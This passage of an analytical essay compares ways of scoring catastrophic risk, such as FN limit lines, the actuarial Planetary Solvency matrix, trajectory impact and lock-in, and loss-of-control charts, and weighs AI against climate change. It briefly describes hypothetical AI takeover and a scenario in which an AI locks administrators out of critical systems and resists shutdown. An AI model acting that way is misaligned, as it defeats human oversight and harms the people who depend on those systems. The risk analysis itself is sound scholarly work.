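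These figures were upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent accepts that the true risk was zero if current physics is right, and that the benefits of research might justify some danger, though they could never make a risk negligible. He argues only that the bounds were not reassuring by themselves, and this argument does not depend on giving weight to future generations. He adds those generations as a separate factor. His calculation is the same as Bostrom's but with ten times the population, and it gives 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the acceptable yearly risk falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²². A reader who rejects that factor can drop it and keep the rest of the argument, which is harder with a threshold measure.

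The same accounting applies to climate change. Kent thought the small risk of a truly catastrophic change in climate, counted properly, might represent more expected harm than the damage people considered likely. An analyst who averages over every outcome has to include the extreme ones for both AI and climate change.

### Limit lines and the penalty for large accidents

Expected deaths treat a thousand separate fatal accidents and one accident that kills a thousand people as equally bad. Safety engineers have long asked whether they should. They call the exceedance curve of a chemical plant or a flood barrier an FN curve, after the frequency F and the number of deaths N. A regulator can then draw a limit line and require the whole curve to stay beneath it. In TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an online engineering textbook, the line has this form:

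F(n) ≤ C / n^α, or equivalently F(n) × n^α ≤ C.

F(n) is the probability, usually per year, of an accident that kills at least n people. C is the highest acceptable probability of an accident that kills anyone, and α sets how steeply that limit falls as n rises.

If C is one in a thousand per year and α is 1, the limit allows an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 10,000 years, and one that kills a hundred or more at most once in 100,000 years. Engineers call this limit risk neutral. If C stays the same and α is 2, the limits fall to once in 100,000 years and once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times the deaths must now be a hundred times less likely, as TU Delft puts it, and engineers call this limit risk averse.

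Every tenfold range of losses contributes equally to a graded measure that raises losses to the power α, the exponent on the line. Along the line, the probability density of a loss of size n is αC / n^(α+1). Multiplying this by n^α gives αC / n, which integrates to αC × ln 10 over any tenfold range. With an exponent of 1, accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people contribute as much to expected deaths as accidents that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. With an exponent of 2, they contribute equally to the expected square of deaths, but each tenfold range contributes only a tenth as many expected deaths as the range below it.

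One argument for a higher exponent is that a large disaster does kinds of harm that small accidents do not. It can overwhelm hospitals or empty a town. But if harm is the square of the number of deaths, one accident that kills a thousand people is as bad as a million accidents that kill one person each. A regulator who applied this rule strictly would let almost a million people die singly to save a thousand from dying together. Few people would defend that, although many would accept giving large disasters a smaller amount of extra weight.

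Governments do not use one exponent consistently. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Dutch safety policy, the Netherlands used risk-averse limits for industrial hazards but counted each death equally in the cost-benefit analyses for its flood defences. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, written while the Dutch government was revising its flood standards, examined whether flood policy should adopt the industrial measures of risk to an individual and risk of many deaths at once. The difference between the two policies was not necessarily a mistake. *How safe is safe enough?* describes the demand for uniform limits on large accidents as confusing equity with efficiency, since a limit protects people from bearing too much risk, while a cost-benefit analysis is used to find the best use of money.

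The exponent decides which of hazards A and B comes first, since B leads on expected deaths and A on squared losses. With losses in billions, the average squares are

A: 0.01 × 8.2² = 0.672

B: 0.10 × 1² + 0.40 × 0.1² = 0.104,

so A leads by about 6.5 to 1. A regulator with a limit line would see a similar reversal. At an exponent of 1, the highest value of F × n is 100 million for B and 82 million for A, so B would break the limit first. At an exponent of 2, A's highest value is almost seven times B's. A graded measure can therefore put extinction first without a threshold and without any mention of future generations.

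Engineers chose these exponents for accidents with perhaps ten or a thousand deaths, however, and the choice matters far more when billions could die. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as 8,200 certain deaths if each death counts equally, but as bad as a single disaster certain to kill 8.2 million if losses are squared. Experience running chemical plants does not show which figure is right. Choosing an exponent at that scale is a moral judgement, and a precise choice is about as hard to defend as a threshold of 10 or 15 percent of the population.

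### A scale in five bands

Estimates of the probability of very large losses are so rough that analysts often use bands. An ambitious example is *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), which the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the professional body for British actuaries, published with the University of Exeter in January 2025. It argues that governments should manage the condition of the planet as actuaries manage the solvency of a pension fund. It proposes a matrix with five levels of severity for each of five kinds of harm: to the economy, human life, the climate, nature and society. The table shows three of them.

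| Severity | Human mortality | Loss of GDP | Climate by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | at least 1%, more than 80 million deaths | at least 1% | below 1.5°C, with limited overshoot |
| Severe | at least 5%, more than 400 million | at least 5% | held to 1.5°C after an overshoot |
| Decimation | at least 10%, more than 800 million | at least 10% | held to 2°C |
| Catastrophic | at least 25%, more than 2 billion | at least 25% | 2°C or more |
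| Extreme | at least 50%, more than 4 billion | at least 50% | 3°C or more |

A second scale divides likelihood into six ranges: below 1 percent, 1 to 10, 10 to 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 90, and 90 percent or more. A user places each risk on both scales.

The lowest band of the mortality scale starts high, at more than 80 million deaths. The worst pandemic in a century does not reach it. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and even twice that number would be less than half the minimum. Trust and colleagues describe present mortality from climate change as "Limited", which by their own definition is this lowest band. At 546,000 heat deaths a year, reaching it would take almost 150 years. They presumably meant that present deaths fall in or below the bottom band, but the matrix has no band for that. A government that used only this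 scale would rate a year with no climate deaths the same as a year with ten million.

The top band, "Extreme", begins at half the population, so it includes both a disaster with 4 billion survivors and a disaster with none. The second kills about 4 billion more people, so even someone who disagrees with Parfit about extinction could find the band too wide. Any banded scale acts as a threshold measure above its highest cutoff, and neither Ord nor Stokes would have much reason to put that cutoff at half the population.

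The likelihood scale has a similar fault at the bottom, where it matters most for AI. A 0.9 percent chance of extinction and a 0.0001 percent chance both count as "extremely unlikely", yet the first means 74 million expected deaths and the second 8,200. An extinction risk could fall by a factor of 9,000 without moving on the matrix. This is odd in a proposal from actuaries, because Trust and colleagues note elsewhere that society accepts only a 0.5 percent chance that an insurance company will fail, and they criticise climate policy for tolerating far worse odds. Their lowest box includes risks on both sides of that 0.5 percent limit, so it can't distinguish a planet that meets the insurers' standard from one that narrowly misses it.

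The matrix is also hard to use for a hazard with several possible outcomes. Hazard B would need one mark for its 10 percent chance of a billion deaths and another for its 50 percent chance of at least 100 million, and the matrix has no rule for combining them. Expected deaths or an exceedance curve would combine them. Some of the matrix's faults are easy to fix: the bands could start at perhaps 10,000 deaths and rise tenfold, extinction could have its own band, and the likelihood boxes could also go down by factors of ten. The lack of a consistent time period is harder to fix. The climate column refers to 2050, but the mortality column has no date, and the likelihoods apply over "a certain timeframe". Four billion deaths by 2050 would be by far the worst event in history, but the same number spread over a thousand years would average 4 million a year.

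Trust and colleagues called the whole matrix illustrative and used it to plot the present position and likely path of climate, nature, society and the economy. They did not plot mortality, because researchers had done very little work on large-scale loss of life from these connected risks. The claim that losses short of extinction have better evidence behind them is true of deaths from heat waves and past epidemics. But for a climate disaster that kills a tenth or a quarter of humanity, the evidence is almost as thin as it is for extinction by AI.

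### How a severity band became a forecast

The matrix puts "more than 4 billion deaths" in the same row as "3°C or more by 2050", and many readers took this as a prediction that the warming would lead to the deaths. David Armstrong McKay, a geographer at the University of Sussex, traced the misreading for climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026). In January 2025 the *Guardian* reported that there could be more than 4 billion deaths at 3°C by 2050. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, later described the numbers as an analysis by the British insurance sector, and as a minimum. He helped start a campaign called 4 Billion Dead. He says a court trying Just Stop Oil activists accepted the figure as an agreed fact.

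Others read the table in the same way. A piece at ZNetwork, *4 billion dead there are no words*, complained that the news media had barely noticed the possibility of at least 4 billion deaths at 3°C. In New Zealand, Jack Santa Barbara wrote that the results projected 2 billion deaths. This reading was especially alarming because Trust and colleagues plotted "Catastrophic" warming before 2050 as highly likely, which on their scale means a probability of at least 90 percent. Anyone who read across the row to "more than 2 billion deaths" would conclude that a quarter of humanity was almost certain to die within twenty-five years.

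Spratt, who writes about climate risk and expects very severe harm at 3°C, divided the death tolls by the time available. If warming reaches 2°C around 2040, 2 billion deaths would mean about 130 million people dying every year from now until then, which he found "simply not credible". When he tried to trace the numbers, a colleague who had worked with the report's authors heard that they came from an earlier paper, *Climate Endgame*. But its lead author, Luke Kemp, one of the two critics of existential-risk definitions above, said it contains no mortality forecasts. Spratt's best guess is that somebody copied the percentages from the GDP column. The two columns match at every level, but this doesn't prove him right.

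The institute has since explained on IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* web page that each column of the matrix should be read separately and that a row is not a scenario. The matrix classes 3°C by 2050 as extreme warming and more than 4 billion deaths as extreme loss of life, but the shared label does not mean that the first causes the second. The page compares the matrix to hospital triage, where a very high temperature and a failing organ may both count as critical although neither need cause the other. The institute adds that 3°C would still be dangerous, and that a full assessment would have to estimate the probability of each outcome and trace how warming might lead to deaths through food, water, disease and conflict.

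This explanation fits the caption of the original matrix, which describes it as a way to rank possible impacts and "not a prediction or central scenario". It fits less well with what one of the report's authors told Armstrong McKay. According to climatetippingpoints.info, the author agreed that no scientific analysis lay behind the death figures, but described them as a hypothetical worst case against which to measure risk. If the figures are a worst case for 3°C, they are a claim about what that much warming might do, not just labels for severity. Under either explanation, the row is not evidence that 4 billion people will die.

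Even as a pure scale of severity, the matrix contains a large moral judgement, because it gives the same label to the loss of half the world's economic output and the deaths of half its people. The Great Depression is a useful test of whether the two deserve the same label. American GDP fell by 30 percent between 1929 and 1933, a loss that would count as "Catastrophic" if it happened worldwide. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, an essay against campaigning on claims of billions of deaths, cites research showing that mortality in the United States fell for almost every age group in those years. People suffered badly from hunger and unemployment, but the share who died was nowhere near the share of output lost.

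The matrix would be more useful for comparing AI with climate change if someone added probabilities to its mortality column. A trial version of the dashboard is now online as Global Tipping Points' *Planetary Solvency Dashboard*. It has tabs for climate, nature, society and the economy, but none for deaths.

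## Grading the long-run future, and scoring size and permanence separately

Suppose a world government took power next year, never lost it, and made life slightly worse for everyone from then on. The takeover would kill nobody, so a death count would score it at zero. It also wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would keep most of its potential. But over a long enough future, a small loss that never ends could add up to more than any famine or war. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi try to count such losses by grading the value of the whole future. Other writers score the size and permanence of a loss separately, on a grid or a chart, and leave the reader to weigh one against the other.

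### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi argue against Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome". They agree with him that the far future matters enormously, but deny that lowering the chance of catastrophe is the only good way to improve it.

They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let x be the action, and let b be a baseline in which somebody simply wastes the time or money. C is an existential catastrophe, and V is the value of the future. Then

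Pₓ = the probability that C does not happen, given x

Kₓ = the expected value of V if C does not happen, given x

and P_b and K_b are the same two quantities for the baseline. If a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is PₓKₓ with the action and P_bK_b without it. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives the gain from the action:

ΔEVₓ = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

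The term (Pₓ − P_b)K_b is the action's existential impact. It is the gain from making survival more likely, with survival valued at what it would be worth without the action. The term Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b) is the trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. Bostrom's rule covers only existential impact.

In the Forethought paper's main example, new bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 percent less valuable at every future time. With K_b set at 1, P_b is 0.99, Pₓ is 1 and Kₓ is 0.95, so

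ΔEVₓ = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Bostrom's rule recommends the world government, although it makes the future worse in expectation.

The result depends on the numbers and on the loss being permanent. If the government removed a 20 percent risk of extinction, the sum would be 0.20 − 0.05, or +0.15, and forming the government would clearly be right. If the government instead removed the original 1 percent risk but had only one chance in ten of lasting forever, and its effects would otherwise fade, the expected loss would be 0.5 percent instead of 5, and the sum would be 0.01 − 0.005, or +0.005. The example shows that following Bostrom's rule can lead to a bad choice. How often it does depends on how often people face a lasting loss that outweighs the risk they would remove.

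### Whether futures are all or nothing

Bostrom's rule would almost never fail if every likely future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and add the condition that no action could move the future out of those two clusters. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones than if they vary continuously.

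One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that good societies may keep improving. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would eventually achieve about 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them.

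Growing wealth may not help. The desire for personal comforts tends to level off as people get richer, so the very rich might spend most of what remains on doing good. But some selfish desires don't level off, such as the wish to live as long as possible. Others level off for one person but not for a group, since many people can each want to be the richest person alive. People who do spend their fortunes on moral goals may also have the wrong goals, such as filling the galaxy with temples to a god who does not exist.

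Dichotomy might also hold if there is a limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace on a restored Earth. Few of us would trade that world for a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. If that world is near the limit, many different futures would be too, and survival would be most of what mattered.

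However, the limit would have to fall within a narrow range, low enough that most surviving civilisations approach it but high enough that today's world has not. Suffering is a more serious problem. A hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad, so badness probably has no matching limit. Bad futures could then fall anywhere along a very long scale instead of clustering near zero. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If the best possible future is only about as good as the happy world above, even a minuscule chance of filling those systems with suffering would make human survival bad in expectation. Somebody who accepted this theory might want to hasten extinction, which is the opposite of Bostrom's rule. Limiting badness as well would avoid this conclusion, but it would imply that, beyond some point, torturing another billion people hardly matters.

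A third argument for Dichotomy, which needs neither moral progress nor a limit on value, is that the best use of resources might be so much better than any other likely use that every future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium" and test whether it could be a thousand times better than the alternatives. If pleasure is what matters, some evidence suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But a factor of two is far less than a thousand, and people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus.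 Pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about valorium.

They have two objections that apply even if it exists. The first is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If groups devoted to producing valorium controlled 30 percent of the stars, the future would be worth about 30 percent of the maximum. Raising their share to 31 percent would improve the long-run future without preventing any catastrophe. This argument is strongest when only a few groups share the stars. If thousands did, their differences might largely average out, and nobody could change the total by much.

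The other objection is that someone who gives equal credence to a future with two clusters and a future spread evenly between good and bad should expect something in between, which is not a dichotomy. This does not hold if the best futures would be vastly better in the two-cluster case, because that case would then dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi answer that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between rival moral theories. They also warn that giving a theory more weight because it allows for more value leads to absurdity, since someone can always invent a theory that allows for still more.

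### Lock-in

Grading the future matters in practice mainly if events short of an existential catastrophe can have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi use "lock-in" to mean civilisation entering a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could enforce a constitution forever by making exact copies of itself, storing them in many places, and reloading old versions to check that its goals had not changed. A dictatorship enforced this way need not end when the dictator died, as dictatorships often have. Settling space could also make an early division of power permanent, because a group that held a star system might be able to defend it indefinitely against a much stronger attacker, given the enormous distances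 between stars. Short-lived events can also matter if they lead to permanent ones. A dictator who was secure for only ten years might use them to gain another twenty, and reach AGI before those ran out.

Longtermists give great weight to the far future. Hutchinson (2026), who is one, argues in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that the effects of deliberate attempts to shape the future usually fade, often within years, whereas extinction has an obvious permanent effect. She allows that AGI might change this, but new technology has often disrupted existing powers as well as strengthening them.

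Replying in the comments, MacAskill roughly estimated a less than 1 percent chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He argued that an AI that took control from humans would still spread, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another technological species would probably evolve. He gave a more than 50 percent chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of Earth's civilisation. He thought the figure was lower for events whose effects people could predict, but not by enough to change his view.

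We can't tell from these odds alone which kind of event deserves more attention, because the rarer one would destroy almost all of the future's value, while a lock-in might change it only a little. A 1 percent chance of losing the entire future is as bad as a 50 percent chance of losing 2 percent of it. If the average lock-in changed the future's value by less than 2 percent, the rarer event could still come first on MacAskill's own numbers. People would also need to know which lock-ins to encourage and which to resist. Hutchinson came to give dangers other than extinction somewhat more priority than she used to, but worried that she was partly following a fashion.

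Scepticism about lock-in doesn't justify Bostrom's rule, however. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, the goal should be the survival of any civilisation that began with humans, including one run by machines. The Forethought paper points out that this goal gives no reason to prevent an AI takeover, even one that kills everyone, because the AI would continue the civilisation. Under that measure, most of the case for ranking AI above climate change would disappear.

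### When a lock-in is already a catastrophe

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has himself argued against applying Bostrom's rule too broadly, suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He thinks that most lock-ins with a predictable bad effect on the long-run future would leave it less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. A lock-in that bad counts as an existential catastrophe even by Greaves's 90 percent line, so Bostrom's rule already covers it.

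The argument about dividing resources is one answer to this, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that a universe split evenly between a good civilisation and a bad one would be an exception. The world government is another exception, since it leaves 95 percent of the future's value intact. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's short summary of the longer paper, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. Even a lock-in that destroyed 60 percent of the future's value would presumably not meet that definition.

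It also isn't enough for most lock-ins to be severe. A 20 percent chance of losing 5 percent of the future is an expected loss of 1 percent, slightly more than the 0.95 percent expected from a 1 percent chance of losing 95 percent of it. Small permanent losses can matter as much in total as large ones if they are much more likely, and they may also be easier to prevent. Nobody has good evidence about how likely either kind is.

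Cotton-Barratt's other objection is harder to answer. Bostrom offered his rule as a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow something else. Showing that the rule sometimes misses the best action does not show that people looking for better actions would find them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest several actions, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and spreading control of AGI among several countries and companies. But they have not shown that pursuing these would do more good than simply trying to prevent catastrophes.

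The Forethought paper proposes a category of "grand challenges" in place of existential risk. These are events for which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. The 0.1 percent mark is also a threshold, but it applies to a graded quantity and is much lower than the line for existential catastrophe.

AI features throughout the argument, but climate change does not. The score for climate change would depend almost entirely on how permanent its effects are. If there were a 10 percent chance that warming would permanently lower the value of the future by 2 percent, eliminating that chance would raise the future's expected value by 0.2 percent, enough to count as a grand challenge. A famine that killed a billion people might not reach 0.1 percent if the world recovered completely and had a long future ahead, a ranking many people would find shocking.

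### Bostrom's grid and a scale of colours

Recording size and permanence separately is one way to avoid hiding the billion deaths in a single total. Bostrom did something close to this in a 2013 paper by placing risks on a grid. One axis is scope, which runs from a single person to a region, the whole world, many generations, and finally nearly all future generations. The other is severity, meaning how badly each person fares. A loss can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing, and crushing losses include death. An existential catastrophe is crushing and affects nearly all future generations.

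An AI takeover that killed everybody would go in that corner. A climate-driven famine that killed a billion people, followed by a full recovery, would be equally severe but only global in scope. Rising seas that drove people from their homes for several centuries might be endurable but affect many generations. Climate change belongs in more than one cell, and the grid does not show whether the famine or the flooding is worse. Its scope axis also combines how many people alive now a loss reaches with how long the loss lasts. Bostrom treated probability as a third quantity, which a funder would have to estimate separately.

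Turchin and Denkenberger's *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale* reduces all of this to one colour per danger. Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how much to worry about an approaching asteroid, based on the chance and force of an impact. Turchin and Denkenberger's version has six colours, from white to purple, and covers smaller global catastrophes as well as existential ones. If the probability of a danger over the next 100 years is known, it determines the colour, which the analyst can adjust for severity and other factors.

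They rate AI red, two steps above global warming, which is yellow. Natural pandemics and supervolcanoes are also yellow, asteroids are green, and full-scale nuclear war is orange, between yellow and red. They don't think anyone knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they base its colour on how much preventive effort it requires. They argue that the right amount of effort often depends little on the exact probability. This reasoning is circular for a funder, who wants the scale to help decide how much effort to spend on AI.

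The rating for warming also depends on what counts as one event. A reader commented on the post that "global warming" needed a more precise definition, since some warming was very likely in the next century. Someone replied that there were two kinds. They said runaway warming might be underestimated, but very little research supported the idea. They also said the accumulated toll of 2 to 6 degrees of warming could be very large, but a global catastrophe should probably be more like a single event, since otherwise cancer would also count. That definition excludes most of the deaths Stokes had in mind.

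Another reader suggested leaving out climate change itself and counting the disasters it might cause, such as worldwide famines. Turchin and Denkenberger rate a large global shortfall in agriculture as orange, and name extreme weather in several places at once as one possible cause. Attributing those crop failures to climate change would give a reason to move part of it up one step, though it would still rank below AI.

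### Severity and persistence in dollars

The *Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, comes closest to measuring size and permanence on separate axes. Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic cost. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

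Two lines divide the chart. Stix and colleagues based the lower one on a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which used $1 billion as its threshold for a cyberattack on data. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion. They call anything below this line a deviation. Above it is "bounded" loss of control, which people can eventually contain at great cost, and at the top is "strict" loss of control, which includes human extinction. They found no accepted figure for the upper, existential line and call its position illustrative. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

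In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, though the AI resists and recovery is slow. The four strict scenarios all end in extinction, the top of the scale, valued at about $550 trillion. That is only around $67,000 for each person alive, so it can include little for future generations.

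The chart has no climate case, but the government assessment suggests where one might go. It set a lower threshold of $100 million for floods, hurricanes and wildfires, or about $140 million today with the same adjustment for inflation. A hurricane that did $1 billion of damage would therefore be a national event by the government's standard but fall below the line on the Apollo chart. Comparing AI with climate change would require using the same threshold for both.

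The chart's axes are severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues found persistence too difficult to cost, so they gave each scenario the same dollar figure for both. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the chart contains no more information than a list of costs. They argue that severity and persistence were nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, but the two clearly differ for a hurricane and slow global warming. The hurricane passes within days, while warming would be very hard to interrupt even in a year when it did little damage.

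Persistence in their sense also differs from permanence. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. If an AI destroyed every seed bank in an hour and then shut itself down, there would be nothing left to interrupt, but the loss might be permanent. They also left human disempowerment out of the study because its outcome was too uncertain. That is unfortunate, because scoring size and permanence separately would be most useful for a takeover that killed few people but lasted forever.

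### The weights a funder must add

A funder with one budget must eventually combine the two scores into one ranking. Adding the scores on the Apollo chart would not give a sound ranking, because the chart is logarithmic. A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62 out of 100 and extinction scores 100, although extinction costs almost 400,000 times as much. If the funder multiplied each score by its probability, a 10 percent chance of extinction would score 10, far below the 62 for a certain loss of $1.4 billion. In dollars, the expected loss from the extinction risk would be about 39,000 times as large.

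Even with a better scale, the funder needs a rule for combining size and permanence. As an invented example, an AI takeover might score 2 out of 10 for size, because it kills few people, and 10 for permanence, while a climate famine scores 7 for size and 4 for permanence. If the funder adds the scores with equal weights, AI ranks higher, by 12 to 11. If size gets more than about 55 percent of the weight, the famine ranks higher. The famine also ranks higher if the funder multiplies the scores, by 28 to 20. These scores don't account for how likely either event is, and Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities.

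Multiplying the scores for size and permanence makes more sense than adding them if the numbers have real units. Let s be the fraction of value lost while the harm lasts, and t the fraction of humanity's future that it affects. If every century is worth the same, the event destroys s × t of the future's value, and multiplying by its probability gives the expected loss. A funder who chooses weights this way ends up with the graded measure that MacAskill and Assadi propose.

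The answer then depends heavily on how long the future is. Suppose climate damage makes life 5 percent worse for two centuries, while a dictatorship enforced by AI makes it 5 percent worse forever. At Thorstad's risk of 20 percent per century, humanity can expect about four more centuries. The climate damage then reduces the future's value by 0.05 × 2/4, or 2.5 percent, and the dictatorship reduces it by 5 percent. Climate change would rank first if its damage were more than twice as likely as the dictatorship. In Bostrom's scenario of ten million centuries, the same climate damage reduces the future's value by one part in 100 million, so climate change would rank first only if its damage were more than five million times as likely as the dictatorship.

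## Whether a large catastrophe becomes a permanent one

The comparison between climate damage and an AI dictatorship assumed that the climate damage would end after two centuries. If the damage instead led to a permanent collapse, it would also be an existential catastrophe, and the threshold and graded measures would differ much less in how they rate it.

Hazard B has a 10 percent chance of killing a billion people, and its existential risk depends on how likely recovery would be. Let q be the probability that a loss of that size leads to permanent collapse. B's existential risk is then 0.1q, which equals hazard A's 1 percent when q is 10 percent. If q is higher, B ranks above A on both existential risk and expected deaths, so a funder no longer has to choose between the measures.

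The break-even value of q is lower if smaller disasters can also be permanent. B has a 40 percent chance of killing 100 million people. If a loss of that size led to permanent collapse one time in a hundred, it would add 0.4 percentage points to B's existential risk, and B would overtake A once q exceeded 6 percent.

It helps to split q into two factors:

q = k × u,

where k is the chance that civilisation collapses after a billion deaths, and u is the chance that it never recovers from such a collapse. Since neither factor can exceed 1, q can't be larger than either of them. If a billion deaths led to collapse one time in five, for example, B would overtake A only if more than half of such collapses were permanent.

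### Collapse after a billion deaths

The Black Death is the closest precedent for hazard B's worst case, in which 12 percent of humanity dies. It killed around a tenth of everyone alive in the fourteenth century, and between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, according to A Happier World, a video series that summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little harm to the continent's technological and economic development, which suggests that k is low.

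The series also describes two local recoveries, which are weaker evidence because a worldwide collapse would leave no undamaged region to send help or carry on in the meantime. The atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people in Hiroshima, yet the city had working water pumps and some trains within days, and its population recovered within a decade. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan. Rome's population fell drastically in the fifth century and did not regain its peak until the 1930s, while people elsewhere built many larger cities.

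Modern societies also depend on one another much more than medieval ones did. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, reports that several academics who study systemic risk at Princeton think civilisation would probably collapse if half the population died, and perhaps if fewer did. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch, agrees. They point out that industries rely on goods from all over the world, and that many systems have become more efficient by giving up their protection against large shocks. Similarly, Beard and Hobson (2024) write in *An Anthology of Global Risk* that even a fairly small volcanic eruption could do worldwide harm if it struck where manufacturing or transport routes are concentrated.

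Rodriguez is more optimistic. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport, communications and government systems for more than six months. Most experts she interviewed thought this extremely unlikely even after a disaster that killed half of humanity, provided it left infrastructure and climate intact. She finds it hard to imagine 4 billion survivors failing to keep these systems running somewhere.

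If she is right about a loss of 50 percent, recovery from a loss of 12 percent should be even more likely, but only if the disaster is one like a pandemic, which kills people and leaves roads and power stations standing. A war that killed a billion people would also destroy much of what the survivors needed, and some of the surviving governments would have nuclear weapons and too little food. The value of k for a billion deaths therefore depends on what causes them.

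### Survivors

Rodriguez also considers what would follow if civilisation did collapse after losing half its people. She thinks the food left in shops and warehouses would feed several billion people for between a few months and a year. People would fight over it, and she estimates that the number of survivors would fall from 4 billion to between 10 million and 100 million. The supplies might last this smaller group as long as a decade or more, giving them time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, and she expects at least 50 million of them to have the knowledge and resources to manage without global trade.

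These deaths also affect the graded measure. If B's worst outcome had a one-in-ten chance of causing a collapse that killed 7 billion more people, B's expected deaths would rise by 0.10 × 0.10 × 7 billion, or 70 million, from 140 million to 210 million. The increase would be the same even if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt everything.

Extinction would require far heavier losses. Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth at between 100 and 1,000 people. She considers a nuclear war that kills 90 percent of humanity and causes a nuclear winter, cooling the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30 degrees and the Southern Hemisphere by only 5 to 10. Farming would probably remain possible in parts of Australia, New Zealand and perhaps South America and Central Africa, so she thinks extinction very unlikely. She thinks it fairly unlikely even if 99.99 percent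 die. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left.

Part of her case is a calculation about scattered groups. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. The result depends heavily on the number of groups. With 80 groups of 100,000 people, the same 99 percent gives a 45 percent chance of extinction, although Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would fail so often.

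She acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 5 percent chance that a single cause, such as a new pathogen or a worldwide failure of farming, would kill every group, extinction would be at least 5 percent likely however many groups there were. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but it would still need continued trade and international cooperation.

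Rodriguez's work is, as she says, only a first step. She spent between one and ten hours on each of several main parts of the argument, and she describes her estimates of leftover supplies as very rough. But many of her figures could be wrong without changing the answer for hazard B, because a billion deaths would leave over 7 billion people alive. For B, nearly all the uncertainty about q concerns whether people would rebuild.

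### Rebuilding industry

In a separate draft on recovery, written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez puts the chance that humanity would regain a technological civilisation at 97 to 99.99 percent. She published the draft more than two years later and warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong.

The calculation starts from the roughly 250,000 years that *Homo sapiens* took to industrialise the first time. Rodriguez expects survivors to be between 3 and 90 times faster, because they would have books, tools and machines to copy, and her range for the wait runs from 100 to 33,000 years. She then estimates the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid, kills everyone first. From the age of the genus *Homo*, she takes this to be 1 in 870,000 each year. The chance of surviving a wait of t years is about

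e^(−t/870,000),

which is 96 percent for 33,000 years and 99.99 percent for 100, close to her published range.

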